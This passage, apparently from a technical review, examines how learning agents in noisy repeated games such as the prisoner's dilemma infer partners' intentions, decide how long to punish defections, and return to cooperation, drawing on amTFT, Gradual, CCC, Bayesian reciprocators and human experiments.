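With h = 5, ε = 5% and p = 0.954, p⁵ is 0.79, so the prior odds are 3.76 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.32. The logarithm of 0.95/0.05 is 2.94. So k* is ½ (5 + 1.32/2.94) = 2.7, which rounds down to 2, and the agent excuses at most two defections in five rounds. With h = 1, the formula reduces to the rule for a single defection.

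The formula is too lenient because it ignores partners that intend only some of their defections. With the priors that Mahadew and Shock measured, an agent that accounts for these partners should excuse only one defection in five rounds at 5% noise and none at 10%, where the original formula still allows two. Mahadew and Shock make the same correction but report that it lowers the limit by at most one.

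### Inference against fixed partners

Mahadew and Shock compared this agent with a similar one that treats the executed moves as the state and so cannot represent accidents. Each agent played against tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and a copy of itself at six noise levels from 0 to 25%. Each combination had 30 runs of 5,000 rounds, each with a different random seed.

Against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better than the other agent until noise reached 25%, when the two were about equal. The advantage seems to have been modest. In the shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose settings, the inferring agent and tit-for-tat both cooperated in 63% of rounds at 10% noise, compared with 57% when the other agent played tit-for-tat. Both learning agents earned 2.57 points per round, less than the 2.64 an unconditional cooperator would have earned. Tit-for-tat resumes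 cooperation as soon as its partner does, so an agent playing against it gains little from knowing why tit-for-tat defected.

Two other features of the agent, how far ahead it planned and its reward for learning, mattered more. When it planned only one round ahead, it almost never cooperated with tit-for-tat, because the benefit of cooperating arrives a round later. Without the reward for learning, neither agent reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds, whereas the full inferring agent did so in 70% at 10% noise.

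A forgiving agent loses points against win-stay lose-shift, because constant defection earns slightly more than cooperation once there are errors. Both agents learned this at every noise level above zero and stopped cooperating. The inferring agent took longer because it began by interpreting the partner's behaviour charitably, so it scored slightly less. Mahadew and Shock also tried the Stag Hunt, a game in which nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, and inferring intentions made little difference there.

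### Why two inferring agents fail together

When the inferring agent played a copy of itself, cooperation collapsed between 10% and 15% noise. The table shows its results and the beliefs it had formed after 500 rounds, where p is its estimate of the probability that the partner will intend to cooperate if both intended to in the previous round.

| Noise, ε | Learned p | p needed to excuse one defection | p⁵ | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Maximum, if both always meant to cooperate |
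|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.95 | 79% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.90 | 61% | 60% | 81% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.85 | 26% | 25% | 72% |

At 5% and 10% noise, the learned p is barely above the level needed to excuse one defection, so a short run of accidents can push it below. The agents then fail in stages:

1. After a few accidents, agent A concludes that B probably meant to defect, and A defects on purpose.
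2. B sees A's defection and infers, this time correctly, that A meant it. B retaliates.
3. A counts B's retaliation as further evidence that B is hostile.
4. Both agents now have lower estimates of p, so each is quicker to treat the next accident as deliberate.

Tit-for-tat players in a feud repeat the same few moves, but between these agents each retaliation also makes the next one more likely. The agents can still interpret evidence well, since at 15% noise, excusing up to two defections in five would correctly classify 97% of fully cooperative and fully hostile runs. But by then the partner is often actually hostile. Tit-for-tat has no beliefs that retaliation could damage, so the same agent never collapsed against it.

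The rate of mutual cooperation is close to p⁵, which suggests that the agents cooperate about as often as they expect cooperation to last through the five rounds they plan for. Mahadew and Shock caution that three data points are too few to establish this.

As noise increased, cooperation declined more gradually for the agent that could not represent accidents, and it was higher than for the inferring agent at high noise. In the runs used to choose settings, two agents that could not represent accidents cooperated with each other in 46% of rounds at 15% noise and 33% at 20%, while two inferring agents cooperated in 37% and 13%.

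Each inferring agent also wrongly assumes here that its partner follows a fixed rule. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, point out the same difficulty for an agent that copies its best estimate of its partner's strategy. The agent's beliefs can settle if the partner's strategy is fixed, but not if the partner is also a Bayesian learner.

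Mahadew and Shock's agents were more stable when they learned more slowly or started out believing that the partner reciprocates. At 5% noise, pairs that revised their estimates every 50 rounds cooperated with each other 82% of the time, compared with 16% for pairs that revised them every 5 rounds. At 15% noise, the initial belief in reciprocation raised mutual cooperation from 26% to 71%, almost the maximum possible. So the collapse of cooperation depends on what the agents believe at the start as well as on the noise. An agent that starts out trusting would presumably also be slower to recognise a real defector, but Mahadew and Shock did not test this.

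### Inferring what kind of partner it is

The Bayesian Reciprocator, which Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, tries to infer its partner's values. It considers whether the partner is selfish, altruistic or a reciprocator like itself. It then chooses the action that maximises

its own payoff + (its belief that the partner is a reciprocator) × (the partner's payoff).

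An agent that can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3 will do so if its belief is above one third, because 3 times the belief is then more than 1.

The agent forgives more readily as its trust grows. At the start it assigns a 50% probability to the partner being a reciprocator and 25% to each of the other types. If the partner then fails to help, and players who mean to help fail by accident 5% of the time, the probability of a reciprocator drops to 9% and the agent stops giving. If the agent had already been 98% sure that the partner was a reciprocator, with 1% for each other type, the same failure would lower that probability only to 83% and the agent would keep giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the importance of first impressions.

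To judge a refusal to help, the agent must also consider what its partner believes. A reciprocator that has just suffered a defection may refuse because it now thinks the agent is selfish. The Bayesian Reciprocator therefore tracks what its partner should have concluded from the events they both saw. Like a player's standing in contrite tit-for-tat, this separates justified retaliation from selfishness.

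Bayesian Reciprocators are also vulnerable when players see different things. In simulations where players met only once but everyone could watch, they sustained cooperation even when more than 20% of actions went wrong, but perception errors of 7.5% were enough for selfish players to take over. In a related model from *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024), observers judge whether someone is good by combining the chances of both kinds of error with their beliefs about how common good people are.

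In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the simple cooperative strategies that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested broke down once the error rate passed 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate. Its apparent large advantage over Mahadew and Shock's agents, whose cooperation collapsed, is hard to judge because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues measured the share of a simulated population that a strategy wins, while Mahadew and Shock measured how often two particular agents cooperate. The Bayesian Reciprocator also begins with a 50% belief that its partner reasons as it does, and a similar starting belief greatly helped Mahadew and Shock's agents.

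The Bayesian Reciprocator also benefits from valuing its partner's payoff. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) varied how much agents valued a partner's payoff separately from their ability to infer the partner's traits, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Agents that inferred their partner's traits but valued only their own payoff mostly defected. Agents that gave enough weight to each other's payoffs kept cooperating, but an agent that gave much more weight than its partner did could be exploited. The Bayesian Reciprocator limits this risk by valuing only the payoffs of partners it believes to be like itself.

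### Whether people judge intentions or outcomes

In the experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues, many players waited for two or three defections before punishing. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) tested whether these players were trying to work out their partner's intentions. They used the same kind of game, with an error rate of 1/8, but showed each player what the partner had intended as well as what had happened.

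| Benefit of cooperating, relative to cost | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% cooperation | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see their partner's intended moves, cooperation returned to roughly the level of games without errors. When the partner's intended and actual moves differed, 82% of players' next choices matched the intended move. Players also switched to simpler strategies based on at most the previous round. This suggests that much of the earlier leniency was an attempt to infer intentions, which became unnecessary once players could see them.

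Some players still took outcomes into account. With the low benefit, about 15% punished accidental defections as well as intended ones. With the high benefit, about 19% overlooked an intended defection if an error had turned it into cooperation.

People put much more weight on outcomes when they won't meet again. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had one player divide $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. One die favoured a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split. Any die could produce any split, so the outcome could differ from the intention shown by the choice of die. The other player could then add or subtract up to $9 at no cost. A selfish outcome lowered this response by $4.29 on average compared with a fair one, while a selfish intention lowered it by only $1.47. Of the 30 people responding,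 11 considered only the outcome, 14 considered both, 5 responded the same way every time, and nobody considered only the intention.

*To Punish or to Leave* suggests that the setting might matter because intentions are presumably a better guide to someone's future behaviour than accidental outcomes. A player who will meet the same partner again needs that guide, whereas a player in a single round can only respond to what has happened. An agent such as CCC, which looks only at its own rewards, uses outcomes in a repeated game, where people rely on outcomes least if they can see intentions.

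Players can also tell each other what they meant. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let participants in a noisy repeated game state their intended move. Most messages were honest, though most participants lied at least once. Communication increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high but reduced it when they were lower.

### What if the agent does not know the noise rate?

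Mahadew and Shock's agent and the Bayesian Reciprocator both use the true error rate in their calculations. This matters because an agent cannot tell from the frequency of defections alone how many were accidents. A partner that defects in 10% of rounds might always mean to cooperate but be subject to 10% noise, or it might be subject to no noise and defect on purpose in 10% of rounds.

An agent that underestimates the error rate will mistake accidents for deliberate defections. Suppose errors occur 5% of the time but the agent assumes 1%. A partner that always means to cooperate will still defect in 5% of rounds, so the agent will conclude that the partner means to cooperate only 96% of the time. It will then judge each accident to be about 81% likely to be deliberate. An agent that overestimates the error rate can be exploited. If it assumes 10%, the partner can deliberately defect in more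 than 5% of rounds and still appear perfectly cooperative.

The agent that Mahadew and Shock used for comparison had no information about the noise rate, ε, so their results do not show how much of the advantage came from representing intentions and how much from knowing ε. They argue that representing intentions matters more, because an agent that doesn't represent its partner's hidden intentions has nothing to apply the noise rate to. But they also report that such an agent recovered much of the advantage when its starting beliefs reflected the noise, though this biased its learning. They leave a fuller comparison to future work.

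An agent that can see its own executed moves can estimate the error rate by counting how often they differ from what it intended and assuming that its partner is equally error-prone. The partner's accidental cooperation also helps with the estimate, because a partner that would normally retaliate has little reason to cooperate on purpose. Mahadew and Shock suggest that an agent could start with a range of possible noise rates and learn the rate and the partner's intentions together. Derived Belief Strategy doesn't require an exact rate, but its threshold still has to suit the amount of noise.

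These methods would be hard to apply to deep agents. The number of plans that Mahadew and Shock's agent must compare grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With two actions and five rounds there are 32 plans, but with four actions and 20 steps there are about a trillion. A neural network also tends to repeat its mistakes, so a second apparent defection in the same situation may add almost no new evidence about what the partner meant.

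## How long to punish

An agent that concludes its partner defected has to decide how long to punish. If the punishment is too short, the partner still gains overall from defecting. If it is too long, each false alarm destroys more cooperation than deterrence requires.

### The shortest punishment that deters

Suppose an agent notices every defection and responds by defecting for k rounds before it cooperates again. The partner does best to defect during those rounds too, so both players earn 1. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a partner that defects once gains 2 points immediately and then loses 2 points in each of the next k rounds. Defecting does not pay if

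2 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

| Rounds of punishment, k | Lowest δ at which it deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.544 |
| 5 | 0.509 |
| Permanent | 0.5 |

One round of punishment is never enough if the partner discounts the future at all, so win-stay lose-shift is not stable with these payoffs. Adding a second round lowers the required δ substantially, but adding every round after the third lowers it only from 0.544 to 0.5. When detection is perfect, punishing for more than three rounds therefore deters very few extra partners.

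Tit-for-tat also punishes for one round, but it deters a partner whose δ is at least 2/3. The partner has to cooperate during that round to restore cooperation, so it earns 0 instead of 1 and loses 3 points instead of 2. A harsher punishment can thus replace a longer one.

*Repeated games* (Munoz-Garcia, 2014) illustrates this with the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's, which fixed their commissions. In the example, each house earns $5 million a round while both charge 8%. A house that undercuts the other earns $7 million that round, and if both return to ordinary competition, each earns $4 million a round. A house therefore gains $2 million by undercutting and loses $1 million in each round of competition that follows. Three rounds of competition deter undercutting only if δ is at least 0.81, and permanent competition does so only if δ is at least 0.67. But a single round of price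 war, in which both earn nothing, deters it if δ is at least 0.4.

In the prisoner's dilemma itself, a player can always get at least 1 point by defecting. An agent therefore cannot make a round of punishment harsher than mutual defection unless its partner cooperates during that round. Otherwise, it can only change how long the punishment lasts.

### When the agent makes mistakes

Let f be the probability that the agent flags a cooperating partner in any one round. The agent then cooperates for 1/f rounds on average before a false alarm and punishes for k, so the share of rounds spent on false punishment is

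fk/(1 + fk).

At f = 1%, this is 3% for three-round punishments, 9% for ten rounds and 50% for a hundred.

The agent will also miss some real defections. Let b be the probability that it flags a partner in a round when the partner defects. Since a cooperating partner already faces punishment with probability f, defecting raises the risk by only b − f, and the expected loss from defecting shrinks accordingly. The loss is also smaller because the cooperation that the partner would forgo is itself worth less, as false alarms will interrupt it. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the two effects combine into a simple condition:

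(b − 2f)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 1.

The table gives the shortest punishment that satisfies this condition at δ = 0.9.

| False alarms, f | Defections caught, b | Shortest sufficient k | Share of rounds spent punishing a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 2 | 2% |
| 1% | 50% | 3 | 3% |
| 1% | 30% | 5 | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 4 | 17% |
| 5% | 30% | 8 | 29% |
| 5% | 20% | None | – |

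With an unreliable detector, the agent needs longer punishments and imposes them on innocent partners more often. In the last row, no punishment length works. At δ = 0.9, the sum of the discounted rounds can never exceed 9, so even permanent punishment fails if b − 2f is below 1/9. With a more patient partner (δ = 0.99), eleven rounds would be enough, but the agent would spend about 35% of its time punishing a cooperator. If b is no more than 2f, the agent can't deter any partner, however patient, without a better detector.

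Small violations may be harder to deter than large ones. Munoz-Garcia's lecture also covers a missile treaty under which spy satellites catch a small violation 10% of the time and a large one 50%, with no false alarms. A small violation gains a country 2 points and a large one 8, yet permanent punishment needs a δ of 0.74 to deter the small violation and only 0.70 to deter the large one. An agent that adds up small gains, as amTFT does, has an advantage here over one that judges each action separately.

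### Why some loss is unavoidable

An agent that punishes for longer than needed adds false punishment without improving its partner's incentives. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, analyses permanent punishment between two partners who see only a noisy signal of each other's effort. As the partners become more patient, their average payoff falls to that of mutual defection, because a false alarm is certain eventually and the rounds after it count for more.

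The same happens with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. At f = 1%, a cooperating partner's discounted average payoff per round under permanent punishment is 2.83 at δ = 0.9, 2.01 at 0.99 and 1.18 at 0.999. With three-round punishments, it is about 2.94 at all three values of δ.

Wolitzky's remedy is to punish permanently only after some of the bad signals, chosen at random, or to punish for a limited time after each one. The best version makes the punishment just severe enough to deter. As long as both players cooperate or defect together, however, even this version costs each of them, per round,

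(gain from defecting) × f/(b − f).

With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the loss is 0.04 points at f = 1% and b = 50%, and 0.4 points at f = 5% and b = 30%. Wolitzky shows that this loss does not depend on δ once δ is high enough for punishment to work. More patient players can punish less, but they then lose more from each punishment. Only a more accurate signal reduces the loss.

Economists first worked through this problem for cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot tell whether a low price is due to weak demand or to a member secretly overproducing. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms compete for several periods, then return to restricting output. If this deters cheating, only weak demand triggers these price wars, but the firms must still carry them out because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

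Players can avoid the loss if the signal shows which of them defected and that player compensates the other. In Wolitzky's example, the compensation is money. The nearest equivalent in the prisoner's dilemma is contrite tit-for-tat, but contrition does not help after a false alarm, when the flagged player has no record of an offence.

### How amTFT sets the length

In games like Coins, the gain from a defection and the cost of a round of punishment both depend on the state of the board, so no single k suits every offence. The amTFT agent calculates a new length each time its partner's accumulated debit passes the alarm threshold θ:

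1. It simulates the game from the current state with both players following their cooperative policies throughout.
2. It simulates the game again with both players following their defecting policies for k steps and their cooperative policies after that.
3. It subtracts the partner's average reward in the second set of simulations from its average in the first. The difference is the partner's loss from a punishment of k steps.
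4. It chooses k so that this loss exceeds the debit times a multiplier, m, which is greater than 1.

If V₂ is the partner's expected discounted reward, the condition is

V₂(cooperate throughout) − V₂(defect for k steps, then cooperate) > m × debit.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's main text prints the two values in the opposite order, which would require the partner to gain from being punished. The proof in their appendix uses the order shown here.

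In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection creates a debit of 2 and each round of punishment reduces the partner's payoff by 2. Without discounting, the agent would punish for two rounds if m = 1.5, three if m = 2 and five if m = 4.

In Coins, each player scores 66 points fewer in a whole game of mutual defection than in one of mutual cooperation. Suppose the partner's thefts have added up to a debit of 3.2 and m is 2. The punishment must then lower the partner's score by more than 6.4 points, which takes about a tenth of a game.

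### The guarantee and its assumptions

Theorem 1 in Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper gives conditions under which this method makes cooperation the partner's best choice. Let d\* be the most that the partner can gain, in any state, by departing once from its cooperative policy. The theorem requires that, in every state,

V₂(both cooperate from now on) − V₂(both defect from now on) > d\*/δ.

A partner that knows exactly how the agent works then does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating and defecting during punishments. If the players start by cooperating and there is no noise, they cooperate forever.

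The condition holds if endless mutual defection would outweigh the largest possible gain. In that case, a long enough finite punishment would also outweigh it, and the agent only has to find the length. The gain is divided by δ because the punishment starts one step after the offence. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the condition becomes 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, or δ > 1/2, which is also the limit for permanent punishment.

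The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The agent knows both players' policies and their values exactly.
- Cooperative policies are interchangeable. Any two of them work together, and all of them divide the rewards in the same way.
- During a punishment of any length, the partner can do no better than follow its defecting policy.

Deep agents violate the first assumption because they only estimate policies and values. The second assumption fails in games where players disagree about what is fair. In the unequal version of Coins, for example, agents that maximised the total payoff punished fairer agents.

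The third assumption holds in the prisoner's dilemma but may fail elsewhere. In Coins, a partner might use the last steps of a punishment to position itself well for the return to cooperation. It would then lose less than the agent had calculated, and the punishment might not deter it. Lerer and Peysakhovich think the assumption is probably a good enough approximation even where it isn't strictly true. Where the approximation isn't good enough, they suggest training a partner against an agent that defects for a known number of steps, and using that partner's reward to calculate k.

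### Choosing the multiplier

Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a higher multiplier, m, lowers the payoff from defecting but also makes false alarms do more harm. With perfect detection, m only has to be slightly above 1/δ, which is about 1.02 at the δ of 0.98 they used to train agents in Coins.

If the agent misses some defections, the punishments it does impose have to make up for the ones it misses. For an agent that judges each defection separately, m has to be at least about

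1/(δ(b − f)).

With δ = 0.98 and f = 1%, this multiplier is 1.15 if the agent catches 90% of defections, 2.1 if it catches 50% and 5.4 if it catches 20%. A higher multiplier would not improve the incentives of a partner that already loses by defecting, but it leaves a margin in case the agent has overestimated how well its detector works.

amTFT also needs a larger multiplier because it delays punishment until the total debit passes θ. If the partner's first theft comes 50 steps before the punishment, a point lost in the punishment counts for only 0.36 points at the time of the theft, so the multiplier would have to be about 2.7 to make that theft unprofitable.

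Because the punishment is proportional to the total debit, the partner loses more than m × θ points to each false alarm, where m is the multiplier and θ is the threshold. Doubling θ therefore doubles the loss per alarm. It also makes alarms from random errors about four times rarer, so the average loss from them roughly halves. Alarms from a constant bias become only half as frequent, so their average loss stays the same. To reduce it, the agent needs better estimates, an allowance or a lower multiplier.

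### A fixed length

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation uses the same number of steps for every punishment. This avoids amTFT's simulations, but the agent punishes a small offence for as long as a large one. If the designer chooses a length that deters the most tempting defection, the agent also punishes every false alarm for that long.

The agent that Morri and colleagues built makes up for some of this by punishing more harshly. Its defecting policy aims both to increase the agent's own reward and to lower the partner's estimated reward. A harsher policy can deter in fewer steps, as with the auction houses' price war. However, it does not reduce the harm from false alarms, since an innocent partner loses about as much in a short, harsh punishment as in a long, mild one with the same deterrent effect.

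Morri and colleagues tested the agent against a partner that was learning with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, a version of the agent that always cooperated earned 0.7 per round while the PPO partner earned 3.7. With punishment, the two together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO agents. This shows that a fixed punishment can teach a learning partner to cooperate, but it is little evidence about how long the punishment should last. Defecting on a cooperator earned 4 in this game instead of 5, so a single round of punishment would have been enough at any δ of at least 0.5.

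Punishment did less well in CleanUp-Lite, a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river and players can zap each other out of action for five rounds. Against a PPO partner, the agent with punishment attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, while the version that always cooperated attempted 31,000. The players' combined reward averaged 16 with punishment and 18 without, but results varied too much between runs for the difference to be reliable. A zapped partner cannot clean, so punishing it also reduces the agent's own supply of apples. Morri and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn when to switch policies and for how long.

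### Punishment that grows with each offence

*Our Meeting With Gradual*, by Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu, proposed a strategy in the 1990s that punishes each new defection for longer than the last. Gradual answers the first defection with one defection, the second with two and the nth with n. After each punishment it cooperates twice to calm its partner, and it ignores any defections the partner makes in the meantime.

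They tested Gradual in a tournament of 12 strategies, with 1,000 moves per game, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and no errors. Gradual came first with 33,416 points, and tit-for-tat came second with 31,411. Most of the lead came from three opponents that did not respond to punishment, one that chose at random and two that repeated a fixed pattern of moves. Gradual earned 1,593 more points than tit-for-tat against these three because it ended up defecting on them most of the time. It gained another 496 against a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection, because its two calming moves ended a cycle of retaliation that ordinary tit-for-tat could not end. The tournament therefore shows that escalation protects a player from partners that cannot be deterred, but it is weak evidence that escalation deters defection.

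The next table compares Gradual with other punishments. It assumes that the agent notices every real defection outside punishment and calming periods, wrongly flags a cooperator in 1% of rounds, and faces a cooperator that does not retaliate.

| Punishment | Rounds exploited by a constant defector, first 1,000 | First 10,000 | Share of rounds spent punishing a cooperator, first 1,000 | First 10,000 |
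|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 250 | 2,500 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 rounds | 91 | 910 | 9% | 9% |
| Gradual | 85 | 277 | 5% | 26% |
| Permanent | 1 | 1 | 90% | 99% |

Over 1,000 rounds, Gradual limits exploitation slightly better than ten-round punishments do, and it punishes a cooperator only about half as much. In longer games, its punishments of an innocent partner keep growing because its count of offences never resets, so the hundredth false alarm leads to a hundred rounds of punishment. By 100,000 rounds, Gradual would have spent about 64% of its time punishing a partner that had always cooperated. Escalation therefore suits short games or games with very reliable detectors.

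Permanent punishment works only if the agent can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole game, not just in each round. Capitaine and colleagues' statistical test does this, so cooperating players lose at most a small, chosen fraction of their payoff. However, the test detects cheating more slowly, so players must be more patient (have a higher δ). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a false-alarm limit of 1%, their theorem requires a δ of about 0.51 if the test detects cheating in one round on average, 0.93 if it takes ten rounds and 0.993 if it takes a hundred.

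### Exploiting every return to cooperation

A partner that always defects can exploit any agent that keeps returning to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that in an infinitely long game, such a partner would exploit amTFT infinitely many times.

The defector earns less this way than it would by cooperating. Against two-round punishments, it averages 2.33 points per round, when it could have earned 3. The agent averages 0.67, which is 0.33 less than if it had given up on cooperation altogether. With ten-round punishments, the agent's loss falls to 0.09 per round. When the agent offers to cooperate again, it loses 1 point if the partner defects, but gains 2 points in every remaining round if the partner has changed. With 100 rounds left, the offer is worth making if there is at least a 0.5% chance that the partner will now cooperate. The objection is stronger in games where one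 exploited step can do serious damage.

Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising the multiplier after each punishment, but they don't say by how much and didn't test the idea. Raising it steadily would make amTFT behave much like Gradual and give it the same weakness. Raising it faster would be worse. If the multiplier doubled each time, the tenth punishment would reduce the partner's payoff by at least 512 times the minimum reduction required of the first. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an innocent partner would receive that tenth punishment after about 1,000 rounds of cooperation.

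An agent could avoid most of this by lengthening the punishment only when a new alarm comes soon after the last punishment ended. At f = 1%, a cooperator has about a 5% chance of triggering an alarm within five rounds of the return to cooperation, and about a 1 in 400 chance of doing so after two returns in a row. A constant defector would trigger an alarm within five rounds of each return 97% of the time, even if the agent caught only half of its defections. A partner could avoid the longer punishment by waiting five rounds before defecting again, but the ordinary punishment would make that unprofitable if its length met the condition above. The rule would work less well for deep agents, whose networks tend to repeat their mistakes. They may flag an innocent partner again soon after each return and punish it for longer each time.

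## Returning to cooperation after punishment

An agent that punishes also needs a rule for when to cooperate again. The return can be timed, as in amTFT, where the agent cooperates after a set number of steps, whatever its partner has done in the meantime. It can be earned, as in tit-for-tat, where the partner has to cooperate first. It can also follow compensation, which CCC allows. The partner makes up the agent's losses, and the agent cooperates once its rewards are high enough.

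A constant defector can exploit an agent every time it returns to cooperation on a timer, but it can exploit tit-for-tat only once, because tit-for-tat waits for its partner to cooperate first. But this requires the partner to cooperate for a round while the agent is still defecting, which earns the partner 0. If both players wait for the other to cooperate first, as two tit-for-tat players do after mutual defection, neither does. A deep agent would also have to recognise cooperation during a punishment, in states that its cooperative training rarely visited. amTFT avoids this problem because it stops updating its partner's debit during a punishment.

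### Two timed punishers

Suppose A and B follow the same simplified rule. Each cooperates until it sees a defection, defects for k rounds, and then cooperates again. While punishing, it ignores what the other player does. A raises a false alarm and starts punishing in round 1. With k = 2, the game continues like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | D | D | C | D | D | C |
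| **B's move** | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| **Payoffs to A, B** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |

B sees A defect in round 1 and punishes in rounds 2 and 3. A returns to cooperation in round 3, sees B's last round of punishment and starts punishing again. B returns to cooperation in round 4 and sees A's new punishment. Each player returns to cooperation while the other is defecting, so the cycle continues unless something else changes.

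For any k, the cycle lasts k + 1 rounds. Each player earns 5 once, 0 once and 1 in the other k − 1 rounds, for an average of

(k + 4)/(k + 1).

When two agents are caught in a loop of retaliation, their average payoff per round is 2.5 if each punishment lasts one round (k = 1), 2 for k = 2 and 1.75 for k = 3. The loop with k = 1 is the tit-for-tat feud. Longer punishments deter more partners, but they also lower the average payoff in the loop, which approaches the mutual-defection payoff of 1 as k grows.

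These figures are calculated from a simplified rule, not measured in an experiment. The loop also depends on the lengths of the two punishments. If A punishes for two rounds and B for one, both cooperate in round 3 and the loop ends. If A punishes for three rounds and B for one, they never cooperate in the same round. In general, the loop persists only if the two lengths, each increased by one, share a common factor greater than one, as equal lengths always do. An amTFT agent recalculates the length from the state of the game at every alarm, so two such agents would probably break the loop eventually.

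### Why the theorem does not rule this out

The theorem by Lerer and Peysakhovich assumes a partner that knows how amTFT works and responds optimally. Such a partner would know when A's punishment would end and would cooperate in the same round as A. In the table, B would have to cooperate in round 3 instead of defecting.

Unlike a best-responding partner, a second amTFT agent has no information about whether A is punishing or for how long. It follows its own timer, which started one round later. The theorem guarantees unbroken cooperation only without noise, and a false alarm violates that condition too. But noise alone would do little damage here, because a best-responding partner would resume cooperating with A after k rounds.

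Lerer and Peysakhovich compare amTFT to win-stay lose-shift because neither requires the partner to cooperate during the punishment. The comparison does not extend to self-play. Two win-stay lose-shift players return to cooperation together because each waits for a round in which both made the same move, but two timed punishers, such as amTFT players, have nothing to synchronise their return.

### Breaking the loop

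Contrition ends the loop if A's first defection was an accident that both players could see, but it does not help after a false alarm. After such an accident, A cooperates throughout B's punishment instead of retaliating. With k = 2, A earns 5, 0 and 0 over three rounds, 4 points less than it would have earned by cooperating, while B earns 1 point more.

A can allow for B's timer without knowing who was at fault by ignoring B's move in the first round after a punishment. A then overlooks B's defection in round 3, and both cooperate from round 4. The two calming moves in Gradual have the same effect. But a partner can defect in the ignored round without being punished. With k = 2, a partner that defects once, defects through the punishment and defects again in the ignored round earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 12, the same as for four rounds of cooperation. The agent therefore has to punish for three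 rounds to keep deterring such a partner, which then earns 13 over five rounds instead of the 15 it would earn by cooperating.

A higher alarm threshold, θ, works only if B can tolerate A's entire punishment without triggering an alarm. Each defection adds 2 to B's debit, so B needs a θ of at least 4 to tolerate two rounds. The debit then stays at 4, and the next defection triggers an alarm.

Raising both agents' thresholds does not help if they set k as amTFT does, because the punishment grows with the debit. With a multiplier of 1.5 and θ = 1, each agent punishes for two rounds after one defection. With θ = 3, each waits for two defections and then punishes for four rounds. The cycle becomes twice as long, and both agents still average a payoff of 2 per round.

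The loop also ends eventually if players sometimes stop punishing early at random. If B stops one round early in the table above, both players cooperate in round 3. If A stops early instead, the players are still out of step, and one of them has to stop early again before they cooperate in the same round. When each player shortens a two-round punishment to one round 10% of the time, the loop lasts roughly 30 rounds on average. Shortening punishments this way slightly weakens deterrence.

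### Would amTFT agents get caught in it?

Two amTFT agents did almost as well as two cooperators in Coins, so they can't have spent much time in such a loop. The payoffs in Coins may partly explain this. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 points per round by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 per round when both defect. In Coins, a player gains 41 points over a whole game by defecting on a cooperator and loses 66 when both defect. A punishment long enough to make B lose a given amount therefore gains A only about 62% of that amount while B is still cooperating. B will usually reach its own threshold only if the multiplier is above about 1.6.

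In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of Pong, an agent gains 14 points by defecting and loses 6 from mutual defection, so almost any punishment should lead the punished agent to retaliate. Two amTFT agents still scored only 1 point less than two cooperators, presumably because false alarms were rare. Repeated retaliation could explain why two amTFT agents did much worse in the risky Pong that Peysakhovich and Lerer tested, but so could frequent false alarms that each led to a single punishment.

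A return to cooperation can also fail because the agents disagree about what cooperation is, as the agents that Stastny and colleagues trained sometimes did. In one of their games, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. An agent that maximises the total will insist on the first option, while one that cares about equality will insist on the second. If each goes back to its own idea of cooperation after punishing, their disagreement restarts the conflict, even if they return at the same time.

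### Giving flowers to a CCC agent

CCC's punishment has no fixed length, so a partner can end it sooner by raising the agent's total reward back above the threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner gives flowers by cooperating while the agent defects, which earns the agent 5 points per round. With a slack of 0.05, the agent's threshold is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85 points per round. After 100 rounds of cooperation, the agent has 300 points and the threshold is 285. If the partner then defects, the agent's total stays at 300 while the threshold keeps rising, and after six rounds the threshold exceeds the total. One round of flowers at that point raises the total to 305, above the new threshold of 304.95, and the agent cooperates again.

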